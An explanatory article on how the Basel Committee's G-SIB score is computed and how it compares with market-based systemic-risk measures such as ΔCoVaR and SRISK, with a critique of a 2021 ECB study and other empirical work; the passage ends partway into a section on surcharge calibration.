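# Do G-SIB scores track systemic risk? The empirical tests, and what they imply for scoring AI models

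## How the G-SIB score and the market-based measures work

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is a bank that regulators have designated because its failure would seriously damage the global financial system. They base this decision mainly on a score. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, computes the score every year from thirteen indicators in five categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-jurisdictional activity. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the resulting list, and the banks on it must hold more equity than other banks.

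Economists have tested the score mostly by comparing it with estimates of systemic risk built from share prices. A common complaint is that the score's thirteen indicators add little information beyond a bank's size. A proposal to rank AI models by several indicators would face the similar complaint that they add little beyond training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Judging either complaint requires knowing how the score and the market-based measures work.

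### Why regulators built the score

In the crisis of 2007–09, distress spread from structured investment vehicles (funds that financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing) to deposit-taking banks and then to investment banks, as the economists Adrian and Brunnermeier described on a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A bank that seeks only its own profit has no reason to consider the harm its collapse would do to others. If its creditors also expect the state to rescue it, they charge it too little interest and monitor it too little, and the bank takes more risk. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of the Basel rules that contains the scoring method, gives both problems as the reason for special treatment.

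The G20 endorsed the idea of extra loss-absorbing equity for such firms at its Seoul summit in November 2010. A year later, the FSB published a package of measures and used the Basel Committee's method to name the first group of G-SIBs, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

The Basel Committee designed the G-SIB score to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system, not how likely the bank is to fail. Credit analysts make a similar distinction when they split the expected loss on a loan into the probability that the borrower defaults and the loss if it does. The score corresponds to the second part, so it is a measure of systemic loss-given-default. Even when supervisors use their judgement to override a score, they may consider only the impact of a failure and not the riskiness of the bank.

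The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, and the equity requirement reduces the chance of that failure. Suppose the failure of one bank would cost the world economy 500 and the failure of another 50, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected damage is 5 for the first bank and 0.5 for the second. To make the two equal, a regulator could require the first bank to hold enough extra equity to bring its chance of failure down to 0.1%. Because the score leaves out the chance of failure, a shaky bank can have a low score and a very safe bank can have a high one.

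### From reported amounts to a score

The Committee's sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world by total exposures (assets plus off-balance-sheet exposures, as counted for the leverage ratio), any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and any that national supervisors add. The Committee then calculates the scores in three steps.

1. Indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the sum of that amount over all banks in the sample.
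2. Category score = the average of the indicator scores in the category.
3. G-SIB score = the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number.

The factor of 10,000 converts a share into basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures has a size score of 300. Each category has a weight of 20% in the final score. Size has only one indicator, so that indicator gets the full 20%. The two cross-jurisdictional activity indicators get 10% each, and the three interconnectedness and three complexity indicators get 6.67% each.

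Substitutability, which concerns how hard it would be for customers to find another provider, is not a plain average of its indicators. Assets under custody (securities a bank keeps for its clients) and payments carry 6.67% each, while underwriting and trading volume carry 3.33% each. According to the Basel Committee's *Finalisation of various technical amendments* (2023), the Committee calculates trading volume by averaging two shares, one for bonds and another for equities and other securities.

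In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability category score at 500, after finding that the category raised the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. With the cap, the category can add at most 100 points to a bank's total. *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*, a Risk.net article, reports that this has kept JPMorgan Chase below the top surcharge bucket for twelve years in a row.

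The example below uses made-up amounts for an invented bank. The sample totals, which are the denominators, are the real ones for the end of 2024, from the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The example includes over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which are contracts that two parties make directly with each other instead of on an exchange, and Level 3 assets, which trade so rarely that a bank has to value them with its own models.

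| Category | Indicator | Bank (€bn) | Sample total (€bn) | Indicator score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2,246 | 112,282 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims | 796 | 26,525 | 300.1 | 274.9 |
| | Liabilities | 544 | 21,778 | 249.8 | |
| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system assets | 249 | 11,305 | 220.3 | 216.8 |
| | Intra-financial system liabilities | 278 | 11,117 | 250.1 | |
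| | Securities outstanding | 364 | 20,204 | 180.2 | |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 2,279 | 227,864 | 100.0 | 200.0 |
| | Payments | 68,978 | 3,448,906 | 200.0 | |
| | Underwriting | 273 | 9,105 | 299.8 | |
| | Trading volume, fixed income | 4,853 | 242,670 | 200.0 (averaged with the next row: 300.0) | |
| | Trading volume, equities and other | 10,035 | 250,876 | 400.0 | |
| Complexity | OTC derivatives, notional | 25,056 | 715,872 | 350.0 | 317.4 |
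| | Level 3 assets | 19 | 756 | 251.3 | |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 156 | 4,445 | 351.0 | |

The five category scores average 241.8, which rounds to 242. The cut-off for designation is 130, so the bank is a G-SIB. A score between 230 and 329 puts it in the second surcharge bucket, which requires extra equity equal to 1.5% of risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness). If those assets came to €700 billion, the surcharge would be €10.5 billion. If only its size score of 200 counted, the bank would be one bucket lower.

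The cap would affect this bank only if its payments or custody business became very large. Suppose its substitutability score rose from 200 to 900. Without the cap, its total score would rise to 382, moving it up to bucket 3. The cap limits the category score to 500, so the total would be 302 and the bank would stay in bucket 2.

The formula applies its weights to a bank's share of each sample total, so even under equal weights, a euro adds more to the score where the total is smaller. At the end-2024 totals, a bank adds one point to its final score by taking on about €56 billion of total exposures or a little over €1.1 billion of Level 3 assets, because the whole sample holds only €756 billion of Level 3 assets. The chapter that sets the 20% weights gives no statistical derivation for them.

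Every score is also relative, so if all the banks in the sample doubled every amount they report, no score would change. A bank with constant total exposures of €1,000 billion would have had a size score of 151 at the end of 2013 and 89 at the end of 2024, because the sample total grew from €66 trillion to €112 trillion. The cut-off has stayed at 130, the level the Committee fixed with end-2012 data. If 77 banks shared every activity equally, each would score about 130, so a designated bank is roughly one with more than an average bank's share of the activity in a sample of very large banks.

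Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cut-off to the G-SIB list or move a bank between buckets, but the Basel Committee requires strong justification and expects such cases to be rare. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower requirement for its own bank than to seek a higher one.

### The buckets and the current list

The G-SIB list of 25 November 2026 contains 29 banks, the same number as in 2025 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, Reuters). The surcharges and score ranges in the table below come from the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, and the names come from *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

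| Bucket | Score | Surcharge (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5 | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
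| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0 | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

The Committee set the thresholds so that the top bucket would start out empty, to deter banks from growing further. If a bank enters it, the Committee will add a sixth bucket with a 4.5% surcharge, and will keep adding higher buckets in the same way. Only two banks changed buckets in 2026: BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and MUFG fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The new surcharges apply from 1 January 2028. Of the five categories, complexity had the greatest effect on score changes that year, according to the FSB, as reported in Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). The Federal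 Reserve sets the requirement for American banks using its own formula, the US surcharge score.

### Value at risk and ΔCoVaR

Economists compare the G-SIB score, which does not depend on share prices, with measures based on share prices. These measures rest on the idea that investors react to information about all of a bank's risks and links, including those that no reporting template covers.

The oldest building block is value at risk (VaR), which describes one firm in isolation. If a bank's 95% VaR over a week is 12%, its shares lose more than 12% in only one week out of twenty.

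Adrian and Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* extends this to the financial system. CoVaR ("Co" for "conditional") is the value at risk of the whole system given that a particular bank is in a particular state. The paper computes it twice for each bank, once with the bank in distress, with a loss equal to its own value at risk, and once with the bank having a median week. The difference, ΔCoVaR, is how much worse the system's bad outcomes become when the bank goes from normal to distressed.

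To estimate it they mainly use quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a line through the average outcome. Quantile regression fits a line through a chosen percentile, in this case the level that the system's losses stay under 95% of the time. The line has the form

system's 95% loss = a + b × bank's loss,

where b is the tail sensitivity: how far the system's bad outcomes worsen for each extra percentage point that the bank loses. Put in the bank's distressed loss, then its median loss, and subtract. The constant a drops out and leaves

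ΔCoVaR = b × (bank's distressed loss − bank's median loss).

A bank with a tail sensitivity of 0.3, a median weekly loss of zero and a distressed loss of 12% has a ΔCoVaR of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 percentage points. A second bank with the same median loss has a weaker link to the system, 0.2, but more volatile shares, so its distressed loss is 20%. Its ΔCoVaR is 0.2 × 20 = 4.0 percentage points, which ranks it above the first. ΔCoVaR thus mixes a bank's influence on the system with the bank's own riskiness, which the Basel Committee deliberately leaves out of its score.

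Adrian and Brunnermeier let the distressed loss differ from bank to bank so that the triggering event is equally likely for every institution. With a fixed loss, say 15%, a conservative bank could come out as more dangerous merely because a 15% loss would be a far more extreme event for it.

In this form, ΔCoVaR is a percentage and does not directly account for the bank's size. The dollar version multiplies it by the market value of the bank's equity, which is Adrian and Brunnermeier's measure of size. If the first bank in the example has equity worth $50 billion and the second $20 billion, the dollar figures are $1.8 billion and $0.8 billion, and the order reverses. The G-SIB score is built from amounts rather than ratios, so any comparison with it will depend a good deal on which version the researcher picks.

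Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from weekly share returns of listed American banks, broker-dealers, insurers and real estate companies between 1971 and mid-2013. Larger firms later had a higher ΔCoVaR, as did firms with more debt relative to equity, more short-term funding of long-term assets, or higher asset valuations. They also built a forecasting version from such characteristics, and its value for the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR seen in the crisis. They call the measure a statistical association, which does not separate a bank's effect on the system from shocks that hit both at once.

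### Marginal expected shortfall and SRISK

The other family of measures works in the opposite direction, from the market to the bank. Marginal expected shortfall is the loss an investor in a bank's shares should expect if the market as a whole falls sharply. In its simplest form, it is the average loss on the bank's shares over the market's worst days in some period. If the shares lost 5% on average on those days, the bank's marginal expected shortfall is 5%.

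On its own this figure says nothing about whether the bank could bear the loss. Brownlees and Engle (2011), in *Volatility, Correlation and Tails for Systemic Risk Measurement*, combined it with the bank's debts to get SRISK, the capital shortfall that one would expect the firm to have after a severe market decline. The formula is

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − LRMES).

D is the book value of the firm's debt, and W is the market value of its equity. The researcher chooses k, the share of assets that a prudent firm should hold as equity. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its equity value that the firm would be expected to lose in a market fall lasting weeks or months.

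Suppose k is 8% and a firm has debt of 900 and equity of 100. Its assets are worth 1,000, so it needs equity of 80 and has 20 to spare. Now suppose the market falls so far that the firm should expect to lose 40% of its equity value. Equity drops to 60 and debt stays at 900, so the firm's assets are now worth 960. It needs equity of 8% of that, or 76.8, so it is short by 16.8. The formula gives the same answer: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.6 = 72 − 55.2 = 16.8.

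With these debts, the firm has a shortfall once its expected equity loss exceeds about 22%. A firm twice as large in every respect would have an SRISK of 33.6, so the measure grows in proportion to size. It is also very sensitive to leverage. If the same assets of 1,000 were funded by debt of 800 and equity of 200, SRISK would be 64 − 110.4 = −46.4, a surplus that researchers normally record as zero. The firm's Basel size score would not change, because its assets are still 1,000, but its SRISK would fall from 16.8 to zero.

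*SRISK* (Brownlees and Engle, 2017) applied the measure to large American institutions and found Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the top contributors as early as the first quarter of 2005. This result accounts for much of the measure's appeal as a yardstick, although predicting which firms will get into trouble is somewhat different from identifying those whose trouble would hurt others most.

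ΔCoVaR estimates the state of the financial system when a given bank is in distress, whereas SRISK estimates the state of a bank when the market has fallen. Adrian and Brunnermeier note that reversing the condition in their own measure makes it identify the institutions most at risk in a crisis, rather than those whose distress is most dangerous. For example, a mid-sized, heavily indebted lender might lose most of its equity in every downturn, yet rivals could take over its business within weeks. A custodian with hardly any debt might come through a crash intact, but closing it for a single day would stop settlement across several markets. The G-SIB score's stated purpose places it with measures like ΔCoVaR, which run from bank to system. Brownlees and Engle defend SRISK by arguing that the harm from a crisis comes from the financial sector's total shortage of capital, and that SRISK is each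 firm's part of that total. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns a different quantity from the one the Basel Committee set out to score.

### The statistics used in the comparisons

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the data points lie exactly on a rising line, at 0 there is no linear relation, and at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line. Suppose five banks have G-SIB scores of 450, 300, 250, 200 and 150, and SRISK values, in the same order, of 60, 20, 30, 10 and 5. The correlation is 0.95, but it drops to 0.76 without the largest bank. This happens often in banking data because a few institutions are much larger than the rest.

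Rank correlation compares only the order of the banks, which makes it less sensitive to very large ones. In the example, one measure ranks the five banks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Only one neighbouring pair is swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.9. For a score used to decide which banks are above a cut-off, the order is arguably what matters. But the rank correlation can be high even when the two measures disagree about the banks near the cut-off, and so about which banks are above it.

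Indicators are collinear when they move so closely together that each adds little information to the others. For example, a bank with large total exposures will usually also have large claims on other financial firms and a large volume of securities outstanding. A regression on collinear indicators may predict well but still give erratic estimates of what each one contributes, because the data contain few banks that are high on one indicator and low on another.

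The first principal component measures the extent of such overlap. To find it, one rescales every indicator to the same average and spread, so that trillions of payments do not outweigh billions of Level 3 assets, and then finds the weighted combination that captures the most of their joint variation. With two indicators, it captures 95% of the variation if their correlation is 0.9 and 50% if they are uncorrelated, which is no more than either indicator captures alone. With thirteen indicators that all had correlations of 0.7 with one another, it would capture 72%. A high percentage shows that the indicators share a common factor, but that factor may not be size. To show that it is, one has to compare the component with total exposures. To show that the score is just a proxy for size, one would also have to show that total exposures alone would designate nearly the same banks.

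### No one observes systemic importance

All of these techniques compare one number with another, and none of the numbers is a bank's true systemic importance, which no one knows. Large banks seldom fail, and when one is about to, governments usually step in before the full damage can occur, so even a failure shows only what the rescue cost, not what a collapse would have cost. Adrian and Brunnermeier add that a bank's spillovers are typically not fully visible in market data either, since other institutions may already have reduced their exposure to it. Every test of the G-SIB score therefore needs a substitute for the true value, whether that is a share-price measure, supervisors' judgment or the few failures on record.

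The resulting uncertainty is large. Suppose the score and ΔCoVaR each had a correlation of 0.7 with true importance. Their correlation with each other could then lie anywhere from −0.02 to 1, depending on whether they err on the same banks. A weak correlation therefore does not show that the score is bad, and a strong one does not establish that it is good. If the score had a correlation of 0.9 with another measure, and that measure had a correlation of only 0.5 with true importance, the score's own correlation with true importance could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. The two measures might agree simply because both are larger for larger banks.

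The Basel Committee based the score on reported indicators partly because it considered them more robust than the model-based measures then available and than methods that rely on a few market variables. By that reasoning, a disagreement between the score and a share-price measure is a reason to doubt the share-price measure first.

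## The 2021 study by ECB economists comparing scores with ΔCoVaR

If share prices contain information about the damage a bank's failure would do, a ranking of banks by ΔCoVaR should resemble a ranking by G-SIB score. Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues (2021) tested this on 73 listed banks in *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?* Four of the five economists worked at the European Central Bank (ECB). They considered whether supervisors could rank banks by ΔCoVaR directly, or keep the score and use ΔCoVaR to set the weight of each indicator. The study rejects the first use and cautiously recommends the second. Its evidence against direct ranking is strong, but its case for the new weights is weaker than it first appears.

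### How they turned ΔCoVaR into a score

Busch and colleagues chose ΔCoVaR over SRISK because, like the G-SIB score, it is meant to measure how a bank's distress affects the financial system. A low correlation between the score and SRISK could arise simply because they measure different things.

The study began with 85 banks from the Committee's assessment samples: 34 European, 31 Asian or Australian and 20 American. Twelve of them, including large cooperative banks such as Crédit Mutuel, Rabobank and Norinchukin, had no usable market data, which left 73.

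The economists used daily share returns to estimate each bank's tail sensitivity and the gap between its distressed and median losses, the two ingredients of ΔCoVaR. They defined a distressed loss as one that the bank's shares exceed on only one day in a hundred. They used the MSCI World, an index of shares in developed countries, to represent the system, so "system" here means the world economy as investors value it, not just the banks. Each estimate used the previous three years of data, or roughly 750 trading days, so the worst 1% amounts to seven or eight days.

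The economists used the percentage version of ΔCoVaR, which does not rise automatically with a bank's size, so their test is harder for the G-SIB score to pass than one using dollar ΔCoVaR would be.

To put the result on the same footing as the G-SIB score, they calculated

ΔCoVaR score = 10,000 × the bank's ΔCoVaR ÷ the sum of ΔCoVaR over the largest 75 banks with data.

If a bank's ΔCoVaR is 2 percentage points and the sum over the sample is 120, its score is 167. This score is also relative, so the large market-wide swings in ΔCoVaR mostly cancel out. Average ΔCoVaR peaked in 2008–09, when distressed losses grew, and again in 2015–17, mainly because bank shares and the world index fell together more strongly on bad days. For the comparison, both 2018 scores use data up to the end of 2017.

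ΔCoVaR combines a bank's influence with its own riskiness, and either could account for the differences between banks. In 2018 the correlation of ΔCoVaR with tail sensitivity was 0.79, and with the distressed loss only 0.24. Busch and colleagues conclude that a bank's rank depends more on spillovers from its distress than on the severity of its losses. The correlations do show that riskiness plays a small part, but they don't establish that there are spillovers, because a bank's shares can also fall together with the market when both depend on the same economy.

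*Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026) suggests how much this can matter, although it uses a different measure. Its score for a bank's impact on other banks had a rank correlation of 0.42 with a conventional measure of how strongly each bank transmits shocks. The correlation fell to 0.30 after controlling for size, and to about zero after also controlling for how closely each bank's shares follow the common movement of bank shares.

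### Correlations with the score and its categories

The table gives the correlation of the ΔCoVaR score with the G-SIB score and with each of its categories. Busch and colleagues calculated the correlations for all banks, and again without Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China.

| | All banks | Without the three Chinese banks |
|---|---|---|
| G-SIB score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
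| Size | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Interconnectedness | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Substitutability | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.32 | 0.34 |

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.30 means that a linear fit on G-SIB scores accounts for 9% of the variation in ΔCoVaR scores. Size has the lowest correlation of the five categories in both columns, so differences in ΔCoVaR among these banks do not mainly reflect their size.

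The correlation of 0.12 with size is also less certain than its reported statistical significance suggests, because the calculation counts each bank once per year, giving 380 observations from about 70 banks. G-SIB scores hardly change from year to year, so the repeated observations add little information. With 70 independent observations, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.23 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations for the whole score and for cross-jurisdictional activity would still be significant, but the one for size would not.

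Adrian and Brunnermeier found that larger American firms later had a higher ΔCoVaR. One likely reason for the difference is that their sample ran from small lenders to the largest banks, while the Basel sample contains only very large banks. A relationship that is clear over a wide range of sizes can disappear within a narrow one. Busch and colleagues also cite López-Espinosa and others, who found that among 54 large banks in 2009–11, reliance on wholesale funding (borrowing from financial markets and other institutions instead of from depositors) was a significant determinant of ΔCoVaR, but relative size was not.

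### Three Chinese banks and the sign for size

In most years of the sample, ICBC, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China had a negative tail sensitivity, meaning that their shares tended to do better on days when the world index did very badly. Taken literally, their ΔCoVaR implies that the world economy would gain from their failure.

Three banks out of 73 can reverse the sign of the correlation because they are extreme on both measures. A correlation multiplies each bank's distance from the average on one measure by its distance from the average on the other, then adds up the products. Suppose the average is 130 on both. A bank with a size score of 350 and a ΔCoVaR score of −50 contributes 220 × −180, or −39,600. A bank that fits the expected pattern, with scores of 200 and 180, contributes 70 × 50, or 3,500, so it takes about eleven such banks to cancel the outlier.

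Busch and colleagues excluded the three banks from most of their later calculations. They had identified them by regressing the ΔCoVaR score on size and looking for the banks furthest from the line. Distance from the line would be a poor reason on its own to exclude a bank, since removing the worst misfits nearly always improves the fit. The better reason is that the three banks have negative tail sensitivity, which makes no sense as a measure of damage. Busch and colleagues attribute the negative values to the choice of index. The MSCI World includes no companies from mainland China, and the Chinese market closes before New York opens, so a fall in New York can affect Chinese share prices only on the following day.

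Their robustness checks support this explanation. In one, they replaced the world index with an index of all the other banks in the sample, which does include Chinese banks. Most of the anomaly disappears with this more suitable index. Including the three banks lowers the rank correlation between the two scores from 0.28 to 0.22 with the world index, but only from 0.28 to 0.27 with the bank index.

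Excluding the three banks is therefore reasonable for describing how ΔCoVaR relates to the indicators for the other banks, provided that one reports both versions, as the study does. But if the index distorts the figures for three Chinese banks so badly that they turn negative, it probably also lowers those of the Chinese banks that stayed in the sample. The exclusion is not reasonable for deciding whether supervisors could use ΔCoVaR as a score, because a method of ranking banks has to be able to rank ICBC, the largest bank in the world by assets.

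### Which banks ΔCoVaR would designate

Supervisors need a list of banks, so Busch and colleagues also made one using ΔCoVaR. For each year, they took as many banks from the top of the ΔCoVaR ranking as there were on the official G-SIB list, then checked how many appeared on both. Between 2014 and 2018, the overlap was 58% without the three Chinese banks and 52% with them.

Even these figures overstate the agreement. About 40% of the banks in the sample were G-SIBs, so a list drawn at random would overlap with the official one by about 40%. An overlap of 58% is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

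In 2018 JPMorgan Chase had the highest G-SIB score but ranked around twentieth by ΔCoVaR. Deutsche Bank ranked fourth by G-SIB score but was in the bottom fifth by ΔCoVaR. Nordea, which was not on the official list, ranked first by ΔCoVaR. Ten banks would have been designated by ΔCoVaR but not by the regulators in at least three of the five years: Bank of Montreal, Bank of Nova Scotia, CIBC, CITIC, Intesa, PNC, Royal Bank of Canada, Toronto Dominion, US Bancorp and Westpac. Half of them are Canadian, which may be partly because Canadian shares trade during the same hours as those of US companies, which make up most of the MSCI World. Two of the ten, Royal Bank of Canada and Toronto Dominion, are on the official list of 2026.

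To see whether the result depended on the way they had estimated ΔCoVaR, they repeated the exercise with four other versions:

| Version of ΔCoVaR | Rank correlation, without the three banks | Overlap | Rank correlation, all banks | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.28 | 58% | 0.22 | 52% |
| All past data instead of three years | 0.20 | 58% | 0.14 | 52% |
| Controls for interest rates and market liquidity | 0.26 | 57% | 0.20 | 52% |
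| Index of other banks as the system | 0.28 | 53% | 0.27 | 50% |
| Distress at the worst 5% of days instead of 1% | 0.32 | 62% | 0.23 | 56% |

The low average agreement is robust, since no version comes close to reproducing the official list. But the positions of individual banks are not robust, because many banks' scores change considerably from one version to the next. No one can observe a bank's true systemic importance, so there is no obvious way to choose the right version. A bank that faced a higher capital requirement because the supervisor used a three-year window could fairly ask why it had not used a longer one.

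ΔCoVaR scores also change more over time than G-SIB scores. The correlation between one year's scores and the next year's was 0.62 for ΔCoVaR and 0.99 for the G-SIB score. Each ΔCoVaR estimate uses three years of data, so consecutive estimates share two of those years. If each estimate were the average of three unrelated yearly numbers, that overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.67. The comparison is rough because a few extreme days determine each estimate, but it suggests that much of the difference between banks' ΔCoVaR scores does not last. Using all past data raises the year-to-year correlation to 0.96, largely because each estimate then reuses almost all of the previous year's data. This version also has the lowest rank correlation with the G-SIB score.

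In ΔCoVaR's favour, official G-SIBs had a higher average ΔCoVaR than other banks in every year from 2007 to 2018, although the gap narrowed after 2011. Share prices can distinguish the two groups on average, but not reliably enough to classify individual banks.

### Using ΔCoVaR to set the weights

The Basel weights were not derived statistically. Busch and colleagues tried to supply such a derivation, using a method that the economists Passmore and von Hafften had earlier applied to SRISK. They set aside the part of ΔCoVaR that no indicator can explain and examined which indicators matter for the rest. The score had twelve indicators then, because the Committee had not yet added trading volume.

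1. Regress each of the other eleven indicators on total exposures and keep only the part that size does not account for. If a bank's size predicts an OTC derivatives score of 180 and its actual score is 300, the remainder is 120.
2. Run a factor analysis on these remainders. This technique combines quantities that move together into a few factors that are uncorrelated with one another. Each indicator has a loading, which says how closely it follows a factor, and the study drops any indicator whose loading is below 0.7 on every factor.
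3. Regress the ΔCoVaR score on total exposures and the factors.
4. Multiply each factor's coefficient by the loadings of its indicators, and rescale the results so that the weights add up to 100%.

Three factors remained after step 2. Cross-border claims and liabilities formed the first, with loadings of about 0.95. Underwriting and OTC derivatives formed the second, and payments and assets under custody formed the third. The table compares the resulting weights with the Basel Committee's, in per cent.

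| Indicator | Basel weight | Weight from ΔCoVaR, without the three banks | Weight from ΔCoVaR, all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 20 | 26.5 | 0 |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 10 | 21.5 | 27 |
| Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 10 | 21.5 | 27 |
| Underwriting | 6.7 | 10.3 | 17 |
| OTC derivatives | 6.7 | 10.0 | 16 |
| Assets under custody | 6.7 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Payments | 6.7 | 5.0 | 6 |
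| The three interconnectedness indicators, Level 3 assets, and trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.7 each | 0 | 0 |

The study's main result is a weight of 43% for the cross-jurisdictional activity category and 27% for size, the most heavily weighted single indicator. The weight for size depends on excluding three banks from the sample. When they are included, the coefficient for size is slightly negative and not significant, and its weight falls to zero. Even without them, the coefficient is significant only at the 10% level. It is also small. For a bank that is average for its size in everything else, raising the total exposures score from 100 to 300 raises the predicted ΔCoVaR score from 149 to 162.

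Size receives a weight of 27% even though it has the lowest correlation with ΔCoVaR. Busch and colleagues point out that a simple correlation does not control for the other indicators, while the regression does. The method also overstates the weight of size, because step 1 attributes to total exposures everything that the other indicators have in common with it. When they applied the same steps to the G-SIB score itself, in which size has a weight of 20% by construction, the method gave size a weight of 67%. With an error that large, the method cannot show that the right weight for size is 27% rather than 20%.

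The zero for interconnectedness also needs caution. Its indicators dropped out in step 2, before ΔCoVaR entered the calculation, because once the effect of size was removed, they did not follow any of the factors closely enough. The cut-off, a loading of 0.7, is a convention. Level 3 assets and trading securities narrowly missed it, with loadings of about 0.65, and intra-financial system assets had a loading of 0.60. The zeros are therefore not evidence that ΔCoVaR is unrelated to these activities.

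The large weight on cross-jurisdictional activity is better supported, because this category has the strongest correlation and the most significant coefficient with or without the Chinese banks. But some of the 43% may reflect the choice of a world index. A bank that earns its money in many countries depends on the world economy, so its shares will tend to fall with a world index even if its failure would do no harm abroad. A bank with mostly domestic business in China or Brazil will follow the index less closely, however much damage it could do at home.

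Random noise in ΔCoVaR does not bias the regression weights if it is unrelated to the indicators, because it cancels out over many observations. But the error for the three Chinese banks is closely related to size, and the effect of the world index is closely related to cross-border business, so both could bias the weights.

The new weights would change very little. The rank correlation between the reweighted scores and the official ones is 0.94, the two lists share 89% of their banks, and very few banks would change buckets. This is because the indicators are so highly correlated with one another that even large changes in the weights leave most banks where they were.

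The reweighted score is also not much closer to ΔCoVaR. Even with the best-fitting coefficients, the regression in step 3 accounts for about 15% of the variation in ΔCoVaR scores. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the official score. No one knows how much of the remaining 85% is noise and how much is information about systemic importance that the indicators miss. Busch and colleagues leave the question to future research, and suggest that supervisors might meanwhile use a high ΔCoVaR as a reason to look more closely at a bank they would otherwise overlook.

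### A different answer from ten euro-area banks

Bianchi, De Luca and Rivieccio (2020), in *CoVaR with volatility clustering, heavy tails and non-linear dependence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that ΔCoVaR seems to be related only to size and interconnectedness, not to cross-jurisdictional activity, complexity or substitutability.

The economists were mainly interested in how to estimate ΔCoVaR. They fitted several statistical models to the share returns of twelve euro-area banks, using the Euro Stoxx 50 index as the system and five years of data for each estimate. Models that allow for extreme losses forecast the system's bad days well, while a model built on the normal distribution failed the same tests. The economists then compared annual averages of ΔCoVaR with G-SIB scores for the ten banks that had both, over 2013–2018. The choice of model made little difference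 to this comparison, and the two measures differed by about 50% on average in every version.

The economists then looked for the category weights that would bring the G-SIB score closest to the ΔCoVaR score. The best weights were 70–82% for interconnectedness, 18–30% for size and zero for the other categories, and they reduced the average gap between the two scores to about 30%. The economists used these weights to infer which categories ΔCoVaR is related to.

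The inference does not follow, because scores can be close to ΔCoVaR scores without being correlated with them. With ten banks, an equal share is 1,000 points. In one of the economists' preferred models, the ΔCoVaR scores are nearly equal, ranging only from 904 to 1,031, while the G-SIB scores range from 443 to 2,016. Putting the weight on the category that varies least between banks brings the G-SIB scores closer to these nearly equal numbers. Interconnectedness varies least, from 498 to 1,450, and complexity varies most, from 239 to 3,149. Even if all ten banks had the same ΔCoVaR, so that it could not be correlated with anything, the procedure would still give interconnectedness a large weight.

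One can calculate ordinary correlations from the averages that Bianchi and colleagues publish. For the same model, the ΔCoVaR score has a correlation of 0.56 with cross-jurisdictional activity, 0.47 with size, 0.24 with interconnectedness, and less than 0.1 with substitutability and complexity. Cross-jurisdictional activity ranks first, as it does in the larger sample of Busch and colleagues. Most of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from the methods. One method gives interconnectedness a high weight because it varies little between banks, while the other gives it no weight because of a cut-off in the factor analysis.

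Ten banks are too few to support firm conclusions. Without Commerzbank, which has by far the lowest ΔCoVaR of the ten, the correlations are 0.44 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 0.09 for size and −0.20 for interconnectedness. Still, all ten banks come from the region that the index covers, and their shares trade during the same hours. If cross-border business is correlated with a higher ΔCoVaR even among these banks, then differences in trading hours and the index's omission of some banks' home markets cannot fully explain the result in the global sample.

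### Surcharges based on dollar ΔCoVaR

A few months before the ECB study, *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021) had used ΔCoVaR differently, to estimate how fast the damage from a bank's failure grows as its G-SIB score rises. Jiron, Passmore and Werman kept the score as it was, except that they removed the cap on substitutability. They then set each surcharge so that the bank's expected damage equals that of the most important bank outside the G-SIB group.

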